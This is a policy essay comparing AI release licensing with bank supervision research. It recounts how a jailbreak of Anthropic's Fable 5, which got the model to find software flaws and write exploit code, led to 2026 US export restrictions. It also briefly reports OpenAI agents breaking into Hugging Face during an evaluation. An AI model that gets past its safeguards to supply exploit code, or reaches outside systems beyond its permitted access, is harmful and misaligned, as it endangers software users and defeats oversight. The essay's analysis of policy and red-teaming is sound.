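Wheeler's main objection, drawn from his time at the FCC, is that licences can end up protecting their holders from competitors. The FCC oversees more than three million licences to use radio frequencies. Congress originally expected broadcasters to provide diverse voices, competition and fairness in return for their licences, but the industry got these expectations weakened or removed. Kapoor and Narayanan similarly call the lobbying for AI licences a form of regulatory capture. They also object on safety grounds, because if a few licensed companies supply everyone, a flaw in one model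 exposes thousands of products at once.

The comparison with radio works only in part. Two stations on one frequency interfere with each other, so the FCC has to exclude some applicants, whereas a safety regulator can license every developer that meets the standard. Compliance still costs a small firm proportionally more than a large one. Suspicion is also fair when the leading companies ask for a rule, although companies sometimes ask for good rules.

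A veto can be used to benefit politicians as well as companies. This danger also appears in cross-country studies of bank supervisors. Smith would give the regulator its own technical experts, money and computers to guard against misguided decisions. In June 2026 the US government began to use something close to a veto over AI releases without any of these safeguards.

### The restrictions of June and July 2026

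In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with an unusual ability to find and exploit flaws in software. Some officials spoke publicly of an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. President Trump's order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), was milder. It gave agencies 60 days to create classified tests of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency would use the tests to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners.

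Section 3(c) of the order rules out reading that part of it as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The order therefore creates no new power to license models, but it does not stop officials from using powers they already have under other laws.

Ten days later they used one. Anthropic had released two versions of a new model on 9 June: Fable 5, which had strong safeguards and was open to the public, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and was available only to vetted partners for defensive work. On 12 June the company received an order to block access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. It could not immediately check users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone.

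The Commerce Department did not publish the order, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as its most likely legal basis. This law lets the department tell a company by private letter that certain exports need a licence, and showing a controlled item to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export. Officials had regularly sent chip companies such letters about particular customers, but never one covering every foreigner in the world.

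Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote to Anthropic that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable that got past its safeguards. The two explanations are compatible because Fable and Mythos share one underlying model, so a good enough jailbreak would give any Fable subscriber the abilities reserved for Mythos users.

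Access then returned in stages, and the restrictions spread to a competitor.

| 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | Public | Vetted partners | Not yet released |
| 12–26 June | Suspended | Suspended | Not yet released |
| 26–30 June | Suspended | Listed US organisations | Small group of partners |
| July | Public again | Listed US organisations, with talks about adding others | Officials cleared a broad launch, as Axios reported on 8 July |

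OpenAI said it had limited its launch at the government's request and had told the government which partners were taking part. Altman called this "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned to open the model to everyone. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a critique by Adam Conner for the Center for American Progress, includes both Altman's statement and the report of the July clearance.

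#### The terms of Anthropic's return

Lutnick allowed the listed organisations to use Mythos again after his department examined the risk of the model reaching the wrong hands, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Four days later he lifted the remaining restrictions. According to DW, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick could bring the restrictions back if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

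Anthropic's own commitments are more specific. For models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, it promised the government early access to the models and their safeguards. It also promised to assign technical staff to help the government's testers, report serious jailbreaks quickly, and provide computing power for official research.

The technical change was small. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a separate AI system that checks both requests and answers, and blocks suspicious ones. The company says it stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. When the classifier blocks something, Fable's users get an answer from an older model instead. It also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

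Anthropic disputes that the jailbreak was dangerous. Amazon's researchers had got Fable to find several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic reports that every other model it tried could write the same code, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. If so, suspending Fable did not stop attackers from getting the same results from other models. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in this finding, which covers only one technique. The company also says Mythos 5 is better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws, so a more serious jailbreak could have given attackers something they could not get elsewhere.

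### A licence without a published standard

Trump's order offered tests but gave the government no veto. The export controls did provide one, but they didn't require any particular tests, so neither measure alone amounted to approval regulation. OpenAI accepted much of both the testing and the veto when it delayed GPT-5.6, though no law required it to. Conner argues that the treatment of Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer, making the framework "voluntary" in name only. The timing supports his argument, but OpenAI has mentioned only the government's request, and it might have agreed without the threat.

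Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in Trump's White House and now has ties to OpenAI, reached a similar conclusion in June. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, which notes that he does not speak for OpenAI, he writes that neither the companies nor the officials knew what a developer had to do to get permission. He also doubted that the government could write a good standard soon. It had dismissed the new head of its AI testing centre within days of hiring him, and the rest of the centre's staff had reportedly been told not to work for much of the crisis. Ball still considers the government's fears about frontier AI legitimate.

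One of his predictions, that officials would refuse every public release until they had a standard, was too pessimistic. They cleared Fable and GPT-5.6 within about two weeks, and reportedly did not finish the framework until early August. But when officials approve releases without a finished standard, outsiders have no way to check whether they had good reasons.

The government did not publish the finished framework either, according to Conner. A developer that has taken part presumably learns the requirements, while a new competitor, a court or a foreign government has to guess. The steamboat law of 1838 had a related weakness because it gave inspectors no criteria at all, though the officials of 2026 may have good criteria that they keep secret. One good reason for some secrecy is that a developer who knows the exact test questions can train a model to pass them, but a regulator can keep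 the questions secret and still publish what counts as a pass.

The dispute over Fable lacked such a pass mark. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had attacked Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before release without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Three days after the release, the US government treated a narrower jailbreak as grounds for suspending the model. More testing would not have settled the disagreement, because the two sides had never agreed how bad a jailbreak had to be to justify a suspension.

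Anthropic has since proposed, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, to score jailbreaks on four questions:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools can do;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how much skill and effort an attacker needs to use it;
- how easily an attacker could find out about it.

The Amazon technique would score low on the first question if Anthropic's tests are right. A scale written by the companies it will be used to judge needs outside checking, but even a flawed public scale would give both sides something specific to argue about.

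#### Suspicion of political motives

Secrecy also makes it easier to suspect that officials are using the veto for something other than safety. The administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, which the Defense Department had labelled a supply-chain risk in February. Conner imagines a president who gives early access to a new model to his own party's national committee but not the opposition's, or who holds back a model that competes with one his family has invested in. He offers no evidence that either has happened, and he accepts that another administration might also have restricted Mythos.

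The treatment of OpenAI is some evidence that officials were not simply pursuing a vendetta against Anthropic. OpenAI had signed its own contract with the Defense Department, yet officials asked it to limit the launch of its next model. This was gentler than their treatment of Anthropic, which they ordered to withdraw a product already in use. Neither fact settles the motive, and a court or a researcher could hardly determine it without seeing the order, the evidence behind it and the criteria.

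The main critics would keep the power. Conner would let the executive restrict a model temporarily, subject to compulsory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set by law. They disagree with the administration mainly about who may use a veto, on what evidence, and who can correct a mistake.

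### Effects on safety

The episode does show that a government can stop the release of a frontier model within hours, at least when the developer is an American company that serves the model from its own systems and obeys the order. In response to the threat, Anthropic also added a classifier and promised the government more access, and its largest competitor delayed a launch. This fits Carpenter and Ezell's argument that a firm that will need approval again has a reason to please the regulator now.

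It is much less clear whether anyone was safer. There is no public comparison of the number of cyberattacks with and without the restrictions, and the full suspension of Fable lasted less than three weeks. The 99% figure measures how well the new classifier blocks a technique its makers already knew about, and attackers will try others. According to Anthropic, the government's testers found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If so, the improvement may have been small.

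The restrictions also harmed safety in some ways. Axios reported that foreign allies lost a tool for defending their computers. Ball argues that developers improve safeguards by watching how large numbers of people use a model, which they cannot do while it is unavailable. He adds that a developer earns back much of a model's training cost in the few months before competitors catch up, so every week of delay is expensive. That loss falls more on the company than on the public, and a regulator could reasonably impose it to prevent a serious attack.

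Later releases have not made the government's role clearer. On 1 September Anthropic made Fable 5.1 generally available and kept Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). The division is the same as in June, and outsiders cannot tell whether it reflects the company's own judgement, its promises to Lutnick or the unpublished framework.

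A release licence would not have covered some of the most serious incidents of 2026, because they happened during training and testing. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation. The voluntary framework covers access before release, but the order does not require officials to check how a developer isolates its test networks. The export controls went slightly further by barring Anthropic's foreign employees from using the models inside the company, but its American employees could still have run tests with the same misconfigured server.

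To prevent such incidents, a licence would have to cover the training run or the laboratory, as Smith proposes. Officials cannot test a model before it exists, so they would have to judge the developer's precautions: how it separates test networks from the internet, who can copy the weights, and when staff must stop an experiment. A licence could make these precautions compulsory. But a training run lasts for months and engineers constantly change the systems around it, so someone would have to check the precautions again after officials granted the licence.

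## Supervisory power and private monitoring compared across banking systems

A government can have officials check a firm while it operates, or it can make the firm publish enough information for lenders and investors to check it. Most countries do both with their banks, but in very different proportions, so banking is a good place to compare the two approaches. The economists James Barth, Gerard Caprio and Ross Levine sent a questionnaire to national bank regulators and got answers from 107 countries, mostly in 1999. At the time, international bodies were urging every country to strengthen its bank supervisors, without broad evidence that this worked.

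Barth, Caprio and Levine (2002), in *Bank Regulation and Supervision*, tentatively concluded that countries did better when they forced banks to disclose accurate information and gave private investors reasons to act on it than when they relied heavily on officials. How far this applies to other industries depends on what they counted as official power, private monitoring and doing better.

### Two theories of what officials do with power

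In one theory, which goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou, officials correct market failures. Depositors usually have too little at stake, and too little information, to check how a bank uses their money. When one bank fails, depositors who cannot tell good banks from bad may withdraw their money from all of them. Deposit insurance discourages such runs, but it gives insured depositors even less reason to care how their bank invests. A supervisor who can read the bank's books and order changes checks the bank in their place.

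The rival theory, usually associated with George Stigler, accepts that markets fail but doubts that officials will put them right. A supervisor who can dismiss a bank's directors can also pressure them to lend to a minister's friends. Banks care much more about a supervisor's decisions than any single voter does, so they will work harder to influence those decisions, through politicians or by offering supervisors well-paid jobs. In a January 2002 draft, Barth and colleagues reasoned that if this theory is right, countries with powerful supervisors should have more corruption and no better banks.

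Someone who distrusts officials can still want the state to make banks disclose reliable information, so that creditors can monitor them. Creditors stand to lose their own money, and thousands of them are harder to bribe than one agency. But they need honest accounts and courts that enforce their claims, and even in rich countries, a large bank can be too complicated for outsiders to understand.

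### What the two indices count

Barth and colleagues used the regulators' answers to build an index of official supervisory power from 14 yes-or-no items and an index of private monitoring from nine. The table groups the items by subject.

| Subject | Official supervisory power | Private monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors | Supervisors can meet a bank's auditors without its consent; auditors must report suspected fraud by managers to supervisors; supervisors can take negligent auditors to court | The bank must have an external audit by a licensed auditor |
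| Commitments kept off the balance sheet | The bank discloses them to supervisors | The bank discloses them to the public |
| Accounts | Supervisors can order the bank to set money aside for losses | The bank cannot count unpaid interest on bad loans as income; it must produce accounts for the whole group; directors are legally liable for misleading information |
| Risk and payouts | Supervisors can suspend dividends, bonuses and management fees (three items) | The bank must publish its procedures for managing risk |
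| Control of the bank | Supervisors can reorganise it, declare it insolvent, suspend owners' rights, override shareholders, replace managers and replace directors (six items) | None |
| Outsiders' reasons to watch | None | No deposit insurance, explicit or in practice; international agencies rate all ten of the largest banks; subordinated debt, which a failed bank repays only after its other debts, can count as capital |

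In the published results, each country's score gives more weight to items that tend to occur together, and the scores average zero. Barth and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they scored countries by the number of items answered yes.

Six of the nine items in the private monitoring index are legal duties of banks or their directors, including the duty to hire an auditor. The study therefore compares laws that make banks inform the public with laws that let officials intervene, rather than markets with regulation. In two rows of the table, the same audit or the same commitments appear on both sides, but the sides differ in who learns about them and what those people can do next.

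Officials also have to enforce a duty to disclose. Barth, Caprio and Levine (2007), in *Reassessing the Rationale and Practice of Bank Regulation and Supervision*, propose a model in which supervisors verify what banks publish, punish those that mislead investors, and help close failing banks. Supervisors would have a different job under this model, but they would still need access to the banks' records.

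Under the study's classification, New York's requirement to publish safety frameworks and the audits that Illinois will require look more like private monitoring than official power. The European Commission's right to restrict a model would count as official power. Citing the study against AI regulation in general would therefore be a mistake. The study also provides little direct evidence for audits. A bank's auditor checks financial statements, which is a much narrower task than judging whether a product is safe, and the published tables give no separate estimate for the audit requirement. A country could score high on private monitoring mainly because of its other disclosure rules or its lack of deposit insurance.

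A country can also score high on both indices. The indices were almost uncorrelated (0.07), so governments were not generally choosing one approach instead of the other.

### Credit and efficiency

Barth and colleagues measured how developed a country's banking system was by bank credit to private borrowers as a share of GDP. They measured efficiency by banks' overhead costs and by the net interest margin, which is the interest a bank earns minus the interest it pays, as a share of its assets. They also looked at bad loans and whether the country had suffered a major banking crisis in the late 1980s or the 1990s.

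They then used regressions to estimate how much an outcome differs between countries that differ on one index but are alike on the other factors included. For credit, efficiency and bad loans, those factors included each country's legal tradition and its rules on capital, on setting up a bank and on banks' other activities. The table shows the difference in each outcome associated with an index score one standard deviation higher, roughly the gap between an average country and one that outscores five-sixths of the others. An asterisk marks estimates too uncertain to rule out chance by the usual 5% standard.

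| Outcome | Higher private monitoring | Higher supervisory power |
|---|---|---|
| Bank credit, share of GDP | 8.9 points higher | 4.2 points lower* |
| Net interest margin | 1.0 point lower | No difference* |
| Overhead costs, share of bank assets | 0.6 points lower* | No difference* |
| Bad loans, share of bank assets | 4.2 points lower | 0.4 points higher* |
| Odds of a major banking crisis | 48% higher* | 24% lower* |

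Barth and colleagues applied the first estimate to Bangladesh, where bank credit was 28% of GDP. One standard deviation more private monitoring would be associated with credit of about 37% of GDP. They stressed that this was an illustration and that a government could not count on the same result from changing its laws. When they also controlled for the state's share of the banking system, the credit estimate fell to 7.1 points and the bad-loan estimate fell to 2.8, which was no longer significant at the 5% level.

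In the study, private monitoring was associated with more lending and fewer bad loans, while supervisory power had no clear association with either. These results give some support to disclosure, but none to the belief that giving supervisors more powers produces better banks.

### Crises

The last row of the table, on crises, is the closest to a measure of safety, and neither index was clearly related to it. Crises were somewhat rarer where supervisors had more power and somewhat more common where private monitoring was stronger. This is contrary to the study's general conclusion, but both differences could easily be chance. The basic crisis regression covered only 52 countries, and its published figures are compatible with anything from about 59% lower odds of a crisis under more powerful supervisors to about 41% higher odds, so the study could have missed a large benefit or a large harm.

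Banking crises were more common in countries with generous deposit insurance. Mexico's scheme was very generous, and its estimated risk of a crisis would have been 12 percentage points lower with an average one. Neither powerful supervisors nor strict capital rules seemed to offset this added risk. Crises also tended to be more common where the law kept banks out of businesses such as securities and insurance. Outside the nine largest economies, crises were less common where rules encouraged banks to spread their lending.

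Barth and colleagues called it a puzzle that private monitoring was associated with better banks but not with fewer crises. In their 2007 paper, they responded to readers who care only about stability by arguing that a financial system that lends too little tends to end up unstable anyway, because governments create special schemes to increase lending. Levine and two other co-authors have also pointed out that a government could practically abolish banking crises by making banks keep all their deposits in reserve, but the banks would then have nothing to lend.

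These are good reasons to judge bank regulation by more than the number of crises, because banks exist to lend. They are also reasons not to apply the result about credit to AI safety. The nearest equivalent of more bank credit is wider use of AI models, which could come with more accidents or fewer.

### Which caused which

All these figures compare countries at roughly one point in time. Suppose a country's banks collapse in 1994 and parliament responds in 1996 by giving supervisors the power to dismiss directors. The data would show a country with powerful supervisors and a banking crisis, even if the new power had since prevented another crisis. *Rethinking Bank Regulation* (Feldman, 2006), a review of a later book by Barth, Caprio and Levine, quotes their comparison with the police: cities with more crime hire more officers, but the officers do not cause the crime.

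Barth and colleagues collected older data on a few rules and found that these had changed very little. For instance, most countries that suffered a crisis had the same restrictions on banks' activities before and after it, and the others mostly loosened theirs. But Barth and colleagues could not find older data for most of the supervisory powers.

Wealth and honest government are another possible explanation. The private monitoring index correlated at 0.62 with a measure of government integrity and, in a related sample of 37 countries, at 0.69 with income per person. A rich country with honest courts is likely to have both banks that publish informative accounts and plenty of lending, even if the accounts do not cause the lending. The main regressions included legal tradition but not national income, so some of the apparent benefit of disclosure may come from being a rich, well-governed country.

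#### Religion and latitude as instruments

Barth and colleagues also used instrumental variables to separate cause from effect. An instrument is a factor that influences the policy and can affect the outcome only through that policy. Researchers use only the part of the policy that the instrument explains, because the outcome cannot have caused that part. Barth and colleagues chose a country's religious make-up, distance from the equator and legal tradition because other scholars had argued that these shaped how governments rule. Private monitoring again went with significantly more bank credit, while supervisory power again had no significant relationship with it.

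These results assume that each instrument, such as latitude, affects bank lending only through the policy being tested. Barth and colleagues tested 13 policies separately with the same instruments, so the assumption can hardly hold for all of them. If latitude affects lending only through disclosure rules, for example, it cannot also affect it only through limits on foreign banks. Latitude could also affect lending through farming, disease or trade. A statistical check did not reject the instruments, but Barth and colleagues conceded that the check was weak. The results therefore add little to the simpler comparisons.

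#### Powers on paper

The questionnaire covered whether supervisors had the power to remove a bank's directors, but not whether they had ever used it, so it measured only formal power. In the related sample, Singapore had the lowest score for supervisory power and the United States the highest, yet few people would conclude that Singapore's supervisor is weak in practice.

This weakness probably affects the two indices unequally. Anyone can see whether banks publish group accounts, but outsiders can rarely see whether a supervisor uses a power in private. If the scores for official power contain more error, the study would tend to understate the effect of those powers, good or bad, because random errors in a measure weaken its correlation with other variables. One of the few measures of supervisors as people is consistent with this, since countries whose supervisors had been in the job longer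 had more developed banking systems, although Barth and colleagues did not count this among their robust findings.

In their 2007 paper, Barth and colleagues accept that the survey cannot measure supervision "on the ground" and argue that nobody else has a good measure either. As of 2005, official assessments by the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) had placed sub-Saharan Africa among the highest-scoring regions for bank supervision, although its agencies were generally short of money. Barth and colleagues suspected political pressure on the assessors. They also replied to critics that their data were more extensive than any others available. Feldman quotes them as saying they would be pleased if the book's main effect were to encourage better measurement.

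### The role of national institutions

The effect of a supervisor's powers may depend on who can stop the supervisor from abusing them. Barth and colleagues tested this in the 2002 study using a measure of political openness that reflected press and broadcasting freedom. For South Korea, close to average on this measure, one standard deviation more supervisory power went with a fall in bank credit of about 9% of GDP. For France, where the media were much freer, it went with a rise of about 7%. If this pattern is real, an average over all countries hides harm in some and benefit in others.

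This was the main argument of their 2006 book, which drew on surveys of about 150 countries. In the 2007 summary, they wrote that stronger supervisory powers lead to worse outcomes except in the very best institutional settings. They thought only about ten countries had good enough institutions to avoid much of the harm. They argued that even a supervisor with every modern power could hardly have disciplined banks with ties to President Suharto's family in Indonesia. They did not think rich democracies were always safe either, since the governor of the Bank of Italy had recently resigned over allegations that he had used his powers to keep out foreign banks and help a favoured Italian one.

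The detailed results in the same paper are less dramatic. Greater supervisory power was associated with less bank development, but the relationship faded after accounting for other regulations. The paper describes the evidence that such powers help in well-governed countries as not strong. These results can justify caution about copying rich countries' rules elsewhere, but they cannot show whether more power over firms would help or harm in the best-governed countries, where much of frontier AI development takes place. Feldman, who worked at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, advised particular care in applying the findings to the United States, because most of the countries in the data were less developed.

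Barth and colleagues' practical advice is easier to apply to AI. They argue that the more discretion supervisors have, the more openly they should have to act, so that the public can see whom they favour. The US government used wide discretion with very little openness in its handling of Anthropic in June 2026, when it published neither its order nor a standard.

### Corruption in bank lending

If officials use their powers to help friends, this should affect who gets loans. Beck, Demirgüç-Kunt and Levine (2005), in *Bank Supervision and Corruption in Lending*, looked for evidence of this in a survey of more than 2,500 firms in 37 countries. Each firm rated how much the corruption of bank officials hindered its business, from 1 (no obstacle) to 4 (a major obstacle). About 65% said it was no obstacle and 7.7% called it a major one. Firms in Canada and Britain averaged 1.03, and firms in Thailand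 averaged 3.14.

Beck and colleagues combined these answers with the two indices and adjusted for each firm's size, owners and industry, and for economic conditions in its country. They also adjusted for how much the firm complained about financing in general, in case some managers were gloomier than others. The table gives the estimated chance that a firm would call corruption a major obstacle in a country that scores higher than a quarter of countries on an index, and in one that scores higher than three quarters.

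| Index | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisory power | 6.8% | 9.2% |
| Private monitoring | 11.1% | 4.9% |

This study has an advantage over the comparison of whole banking systems because its answers come from borrowers rather than regulators. But all the firms in a country are under the same banking law, so the sample for measuring the law's effects is 37 countries, not 2,500 firms.

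The link between powerful supervisors and corruption in lending was also fragile. It lost statistical significance when Beck and colleagues controlled for the quality of the legal system, the effectiveness of government and national corruption. Corrupt governments may be more inclined to give officials wide powers. The link between private monitoring and corruption in lending weakened but remained when they controlled for national income, and disclosure rules seemed to help most where courts worked well. They found no group of countries, however well governed, in which greater supervisory power went with less corruption in lending.

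These data therefore partly support the theory that officials serve themselves, but they don't support the theory that officials clean up the market. Beck and colleagues explicitly reject leaving banks alone, because the rules associated with cleaner lending were legal requirements. An earlier version of their paper, *Bank Supervision and Corporate Finance*, covered almost 5,000 firms in 49 countries and found that powerful supervision did less harm when the agency was independent of both the government and the banks.

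### What changed after the 2008 crisis

The World Bank's *Bank Regulation and Supervision*, a summary of its 2011–12 survey of 143 jurisdictions, compared countries that had a banking crisis in 2007–09 with countries that did not. One of its three authors, Demirgüç-Kunt, had also worked on the corruption study.

Some of the results contradict the earlier ones. Regulators in crisis countries had been less able to force troubled banks to raise capital, set money aside for losses or suspend bonuses, and the original index includes the last two of these powers. Banks in those countries had also faced fewer restrictions on activities such as insurance and real estate, but the 2002 study had linked such restrictions to more crises.

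Crisis countries had stronger disclosure rules than other countries, but their private investors had weaker incentives to watch banks' risks. This partly agrees with Barth and colleagues, who had always argued that investors need both information and a reason to act on it. An index that combines the two can miss this difference, because stronger disclosure can offset weaker incentives in a country's score. The banking evidence does not show whether AI developers' customers and investors have strong enough reasons to watch them.

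The World Bank's summary says that strong supervision combined with private incentives "does work", but its comparison is too simple to establish this. It examined one rule at a time and did not adjust for other differences between countries. The crisis began in the United States and mainly hit rich countries, which tend to have complicated banks and detailed disclosure rules in any case. The three authors say that the tests do not imply causation.

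In *The Evolution and Impact of Bank Regulations*, Barth, Caprio and Levine drew the opposite lesson from the same survey. They reported that many countries had given supervisors more discretion and that several had weakened investors' incentives to watch banks. They called many of the changes counterproductive, but admitted that it was difficult to draw causal conclusions from the data.

Repeated surveys allow researchers to use a better method, which is to compare a country with itself before and after it changes its rules. *Bank Regulation and Supervision in 180 Countries from 1999 to 2011* (Barth, Caprio and Levine, 2013) provides measures for doing this. The method controls for differences between countries that stay fixed, such as climate and legal tradition, but the results may still reflect whatever prompted the change, such as a recent crisis or one that officials saw coming. Studies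 that follow individual banks within one country, all under the same law, can avoid more of these problems, and several have found that closer supervision makes banks less risky.

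## What inspections and examinations change

*The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2018) measures what supervisors contribute apart from the rules they enforce. It studies an office that supervised American savings banks and moved from Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas in September 1983. Of the 48 people in the office's supervision department, 37 resigned, including the head. The rules for savings banks and the office's legal powers stayed the same.

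The office oversaw savings and loan associations (S&Ls) in the ninth of twelve districts, which covered Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas. S&Ls took deposits and mostly lent to home buyers. Texas had tried to get the office since the 1950s and succeeded after Arkansas lost an influential senator. The official reason for the move to Dallas was that the city had better flights. Neither reason had anything to do with how risky the district's S&Ls were, so the move is a good natural experiment.

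Only two of the employees who moved were field supervisors. They split the district along the Red River and shared nearly 500 S&Ls. A few years later, the normal maximum was three S&Ls per supervisor.

A separate group of federal examiners remained, but they only checked the books for breaches of the rules and could not demand corrections. The supervisors' job was to judge whether the loans were sound and the managers competent, and to press boards of directors to fix problems. After the move, examinations per S&L fell by 28%, and many of the remaining ones took only part of a day. Restoring normal supervision took at least two years, partly because the Reagan administration was cutting federal staff.

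### Lending without supervisors

Congress had recently allowed S&Ls to put more money into offices, shops, land and construction. These loans went bad more often than home loans, and few S&L managers knew the business. Kandrac and Schlusche tracked the share of each S&L's assets in such investments and compared how it changed in the ninth district and elsewhere. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the move, as they had in the year before it.

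The ninth district produced a lot of oil, so its economy may have differed from the rest of the country in ways that affected lending. Kandrac and Schlusche therefore used several comparison groups, all made up of federally chartered S&Ls under nearly identical rules. The table gives results from an earlier version of the paper, Kandrac and Schlusche (2017). The last column adjusts for the local economy and each S&L's finances, and an asterisk marks an estimate that is not statistically significant at the 5% level.

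| Comparison | Extra risky investments (percentage points of assets) | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Ninth district and all other districts | 5.0 | 3.3 |
| Ninth district and the neighbouring Atlanta district | 4.7 | 3.0 |
| 167 ninth-district S&Ls and 167 similar ones elsewhere | 5.1 | 3.3 |
| Ninth district and five other oil states | 3.0 | 2.9* |
| Arkansas and Missouri, which both had little oil | 9.1 | 5.0 |

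Risky investments made up 9.8% of assets in the ninth district at the end of 1982, so an extra five percentage points was a large increase. The table shows averages up to mid-1985, and by the end of that year the gap had grown to more than seven points. The district's S&Ls also grew 15% to 21% faster than other S&Ls.

Their reported capital, the cushion that absorbs losses, even improved slightly relative to S&Ls in other districts. They achieved this with accounting items such as goodwill and deferred losses. Without those items, their capital fell by about 1% of assets relative to the others, when the industry's average reported capital was only about 3.5%. An official who relied on the reports would have thought the S&Ls were getting safer.

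Three checks together provide convincing evidence that the loss of supervisors caused the increase in risky lending. Oil is an unlikely explanation, since the gap was widest between two states that produced little of it. Kandrac and Schlusche also found no significant rise in risky lending at similar commercial banks in the ninth district, which had a different supervisor. Finally, if a hidden financial shock had hit the S&Ls, the weakest should have taken on the most extra risk, but they took on no more than the strong ones.

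At the beginning of 1986, ten of the other districts sent 250 supervisors and examiners to the ninth district for six weeks. Examinations more than tripled from 1985, enforcement actions increased by 76%, and staff referred over 500 cases to the Justice Department for possible prosecution. The extra risk-taking stopped when the visitors arrived, even though they knew little about the individual S&Ls. Falling property prices in the oil states may also have discouraged new lending, so the end of the extra risk-taking is weaker evidence of supervision's effect than its start.

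#### How many S&Ls failed because of it

Hundreds of S&Ls failed later in the 1980s. Kandrac and Schlusche used failures in the other districts to estimate how much risky investments and weak capital raised the odds of failure. They applied this estimate to the extra risk in the ninth district and calculated that the loss of supervisors raised the odds of failure by 30%, equivalent to raising the chance of failure from 26% to about 31%. They estimated that this led to roughly 24 additional failures, which cost the deposit insurance fund about $5.4 billion.

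They call this calculation naive, and its result is an estimate, not a count of observed failures. The total of 24 also seems to cover all the nearly 500 S&Ls in the district. Five percent of the roughly 170 with federal charters, the group whose lending they studied, would be eight or nine.

The evidence on the cost of each failure is more direct. Between 1983 and 1990, failed S&Ls in the ninth district cost the insurance fund 81% of their assets, compared with 36% in the next most expensive district. Failed commercial banks there were not unusually expensive. The S&Ls had often been short of capital long before officials closed them, which gave them time to lose more money. The published version, Kandrac and Schlusche (2021), likewise attributes the higher costs to slow closures and a larger share of bad assets.

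This experiment removed almost all supervision for two years, so a government cannot use it to predict the effect of a 10% budget cut. S&Ls also had an unusually strong reason to gamble, because they had little capital of their own left to lose and the government insured their depositors. AI developers have no insured deposits, but part of the harm from their accidents also falls on others.

### Extra hours at similar banks

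Regulators more often have to decide how to divide their staff's time between firms. In a New York Fed study of supervisory hours, *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2016) matched the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district, which get extra supervisory attention because of their rank, with similar banks that ranked lower in other districts.

The matched banks were similar in size, share of local deposits, organisational complexity and variety of lending, among other things. Hirtle and colleagues did not match banks on results that supervision might have changed. If supervisors had helped a bank reduce its bad loans, comparing it with a bank that had equally few would have hidden the benefit.

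The top-ranked banks had 15% to 25% lower ratios of non-performing loans, meaning loans that borrowers had stopped repaying as agreed. Their earnings and share prices were also steadier, and the difference in risk was greatest in downturns, when a bank failure does the most damage. Hirtle and colleagues estimate that 20% more supervisory hours were associated with 9% to 10% less volatile earnings. They compare the resulting protection against failure to that provided by an extra 1.5 to 2 percentage points of capital.

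The study found no sign that this lowered banks' profits, and loans and assets did not grow significantly more slowly. One possible reason is that supervisors strengthen a bank's risk managers against colleagues who want quick profits. Supervisors also see many banks and can pass on good practices. But the study measured the hours supervisors spent, so it cannot show which of their activities helped.

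Large banks rarely fail, so Hirtle and colleagues studied signs of risk instead of failures. They concede that being a district's leading bank may bring advantages, such as weaker competition, that their matching did not fully capture. The evidence for a causal effect is therefore weaker than in the S&L study, where supervision changed abruptly. Both studies are by economists at the Federal Reserve, which supervises banks. Outsiders cannot easily repeat the New York study because the records of supervisory hours are confidential.

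### Whether supervisors see failures coming

Supervisors can prevent a failure only if they notice the danger early enough. In *Supervising Failing Banks*, Correia, Luck and Verner (2025) studied confidential records of more than 200,000 examinations of American commercial banks between 2000 and 2023. About 550 of the roughly 10,000 banks failed. After an examination, supervisors rate a bank from 1 (strong) to 5 (critically deficient) based on its capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk.

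In the year before banks failed, 70% of their ratings were a 5 and only 7% were a 1 or 2. Of banks rated 5 at any time, about 30% failed within three years, compared with 6% of those rated 4 and almost none of those rated 1 or 2. Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in March 2023 with a rating of 2, was a rare exception.

Supervisors were much worse at predicting failures several years ahead. Correia, Luck and Verner (2026), in a later presentation of the study, compared the ratings with warning signs in banks' accounts and called the ratings "reactive, rather than proactive". Given one bank that failed within a year and one that survived, a model using the ratings picked out the failing bank about 96% of the time, slightly better than a model using the accounts. For failures four to five years away, the ratings model was right about 66% of the time and the accounts model about 78%. Fast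 growth in lending was an especially useful early sign.

Even the short-term success arises partly because officials usually decide when to close a failing bank. Supervisors who give a bank a 5 are therefore partly predicting what other officials will do. Of 557 failures since 2000, all but 28 happened on a Friday, the deposit insurer's preferred day for closing banks.

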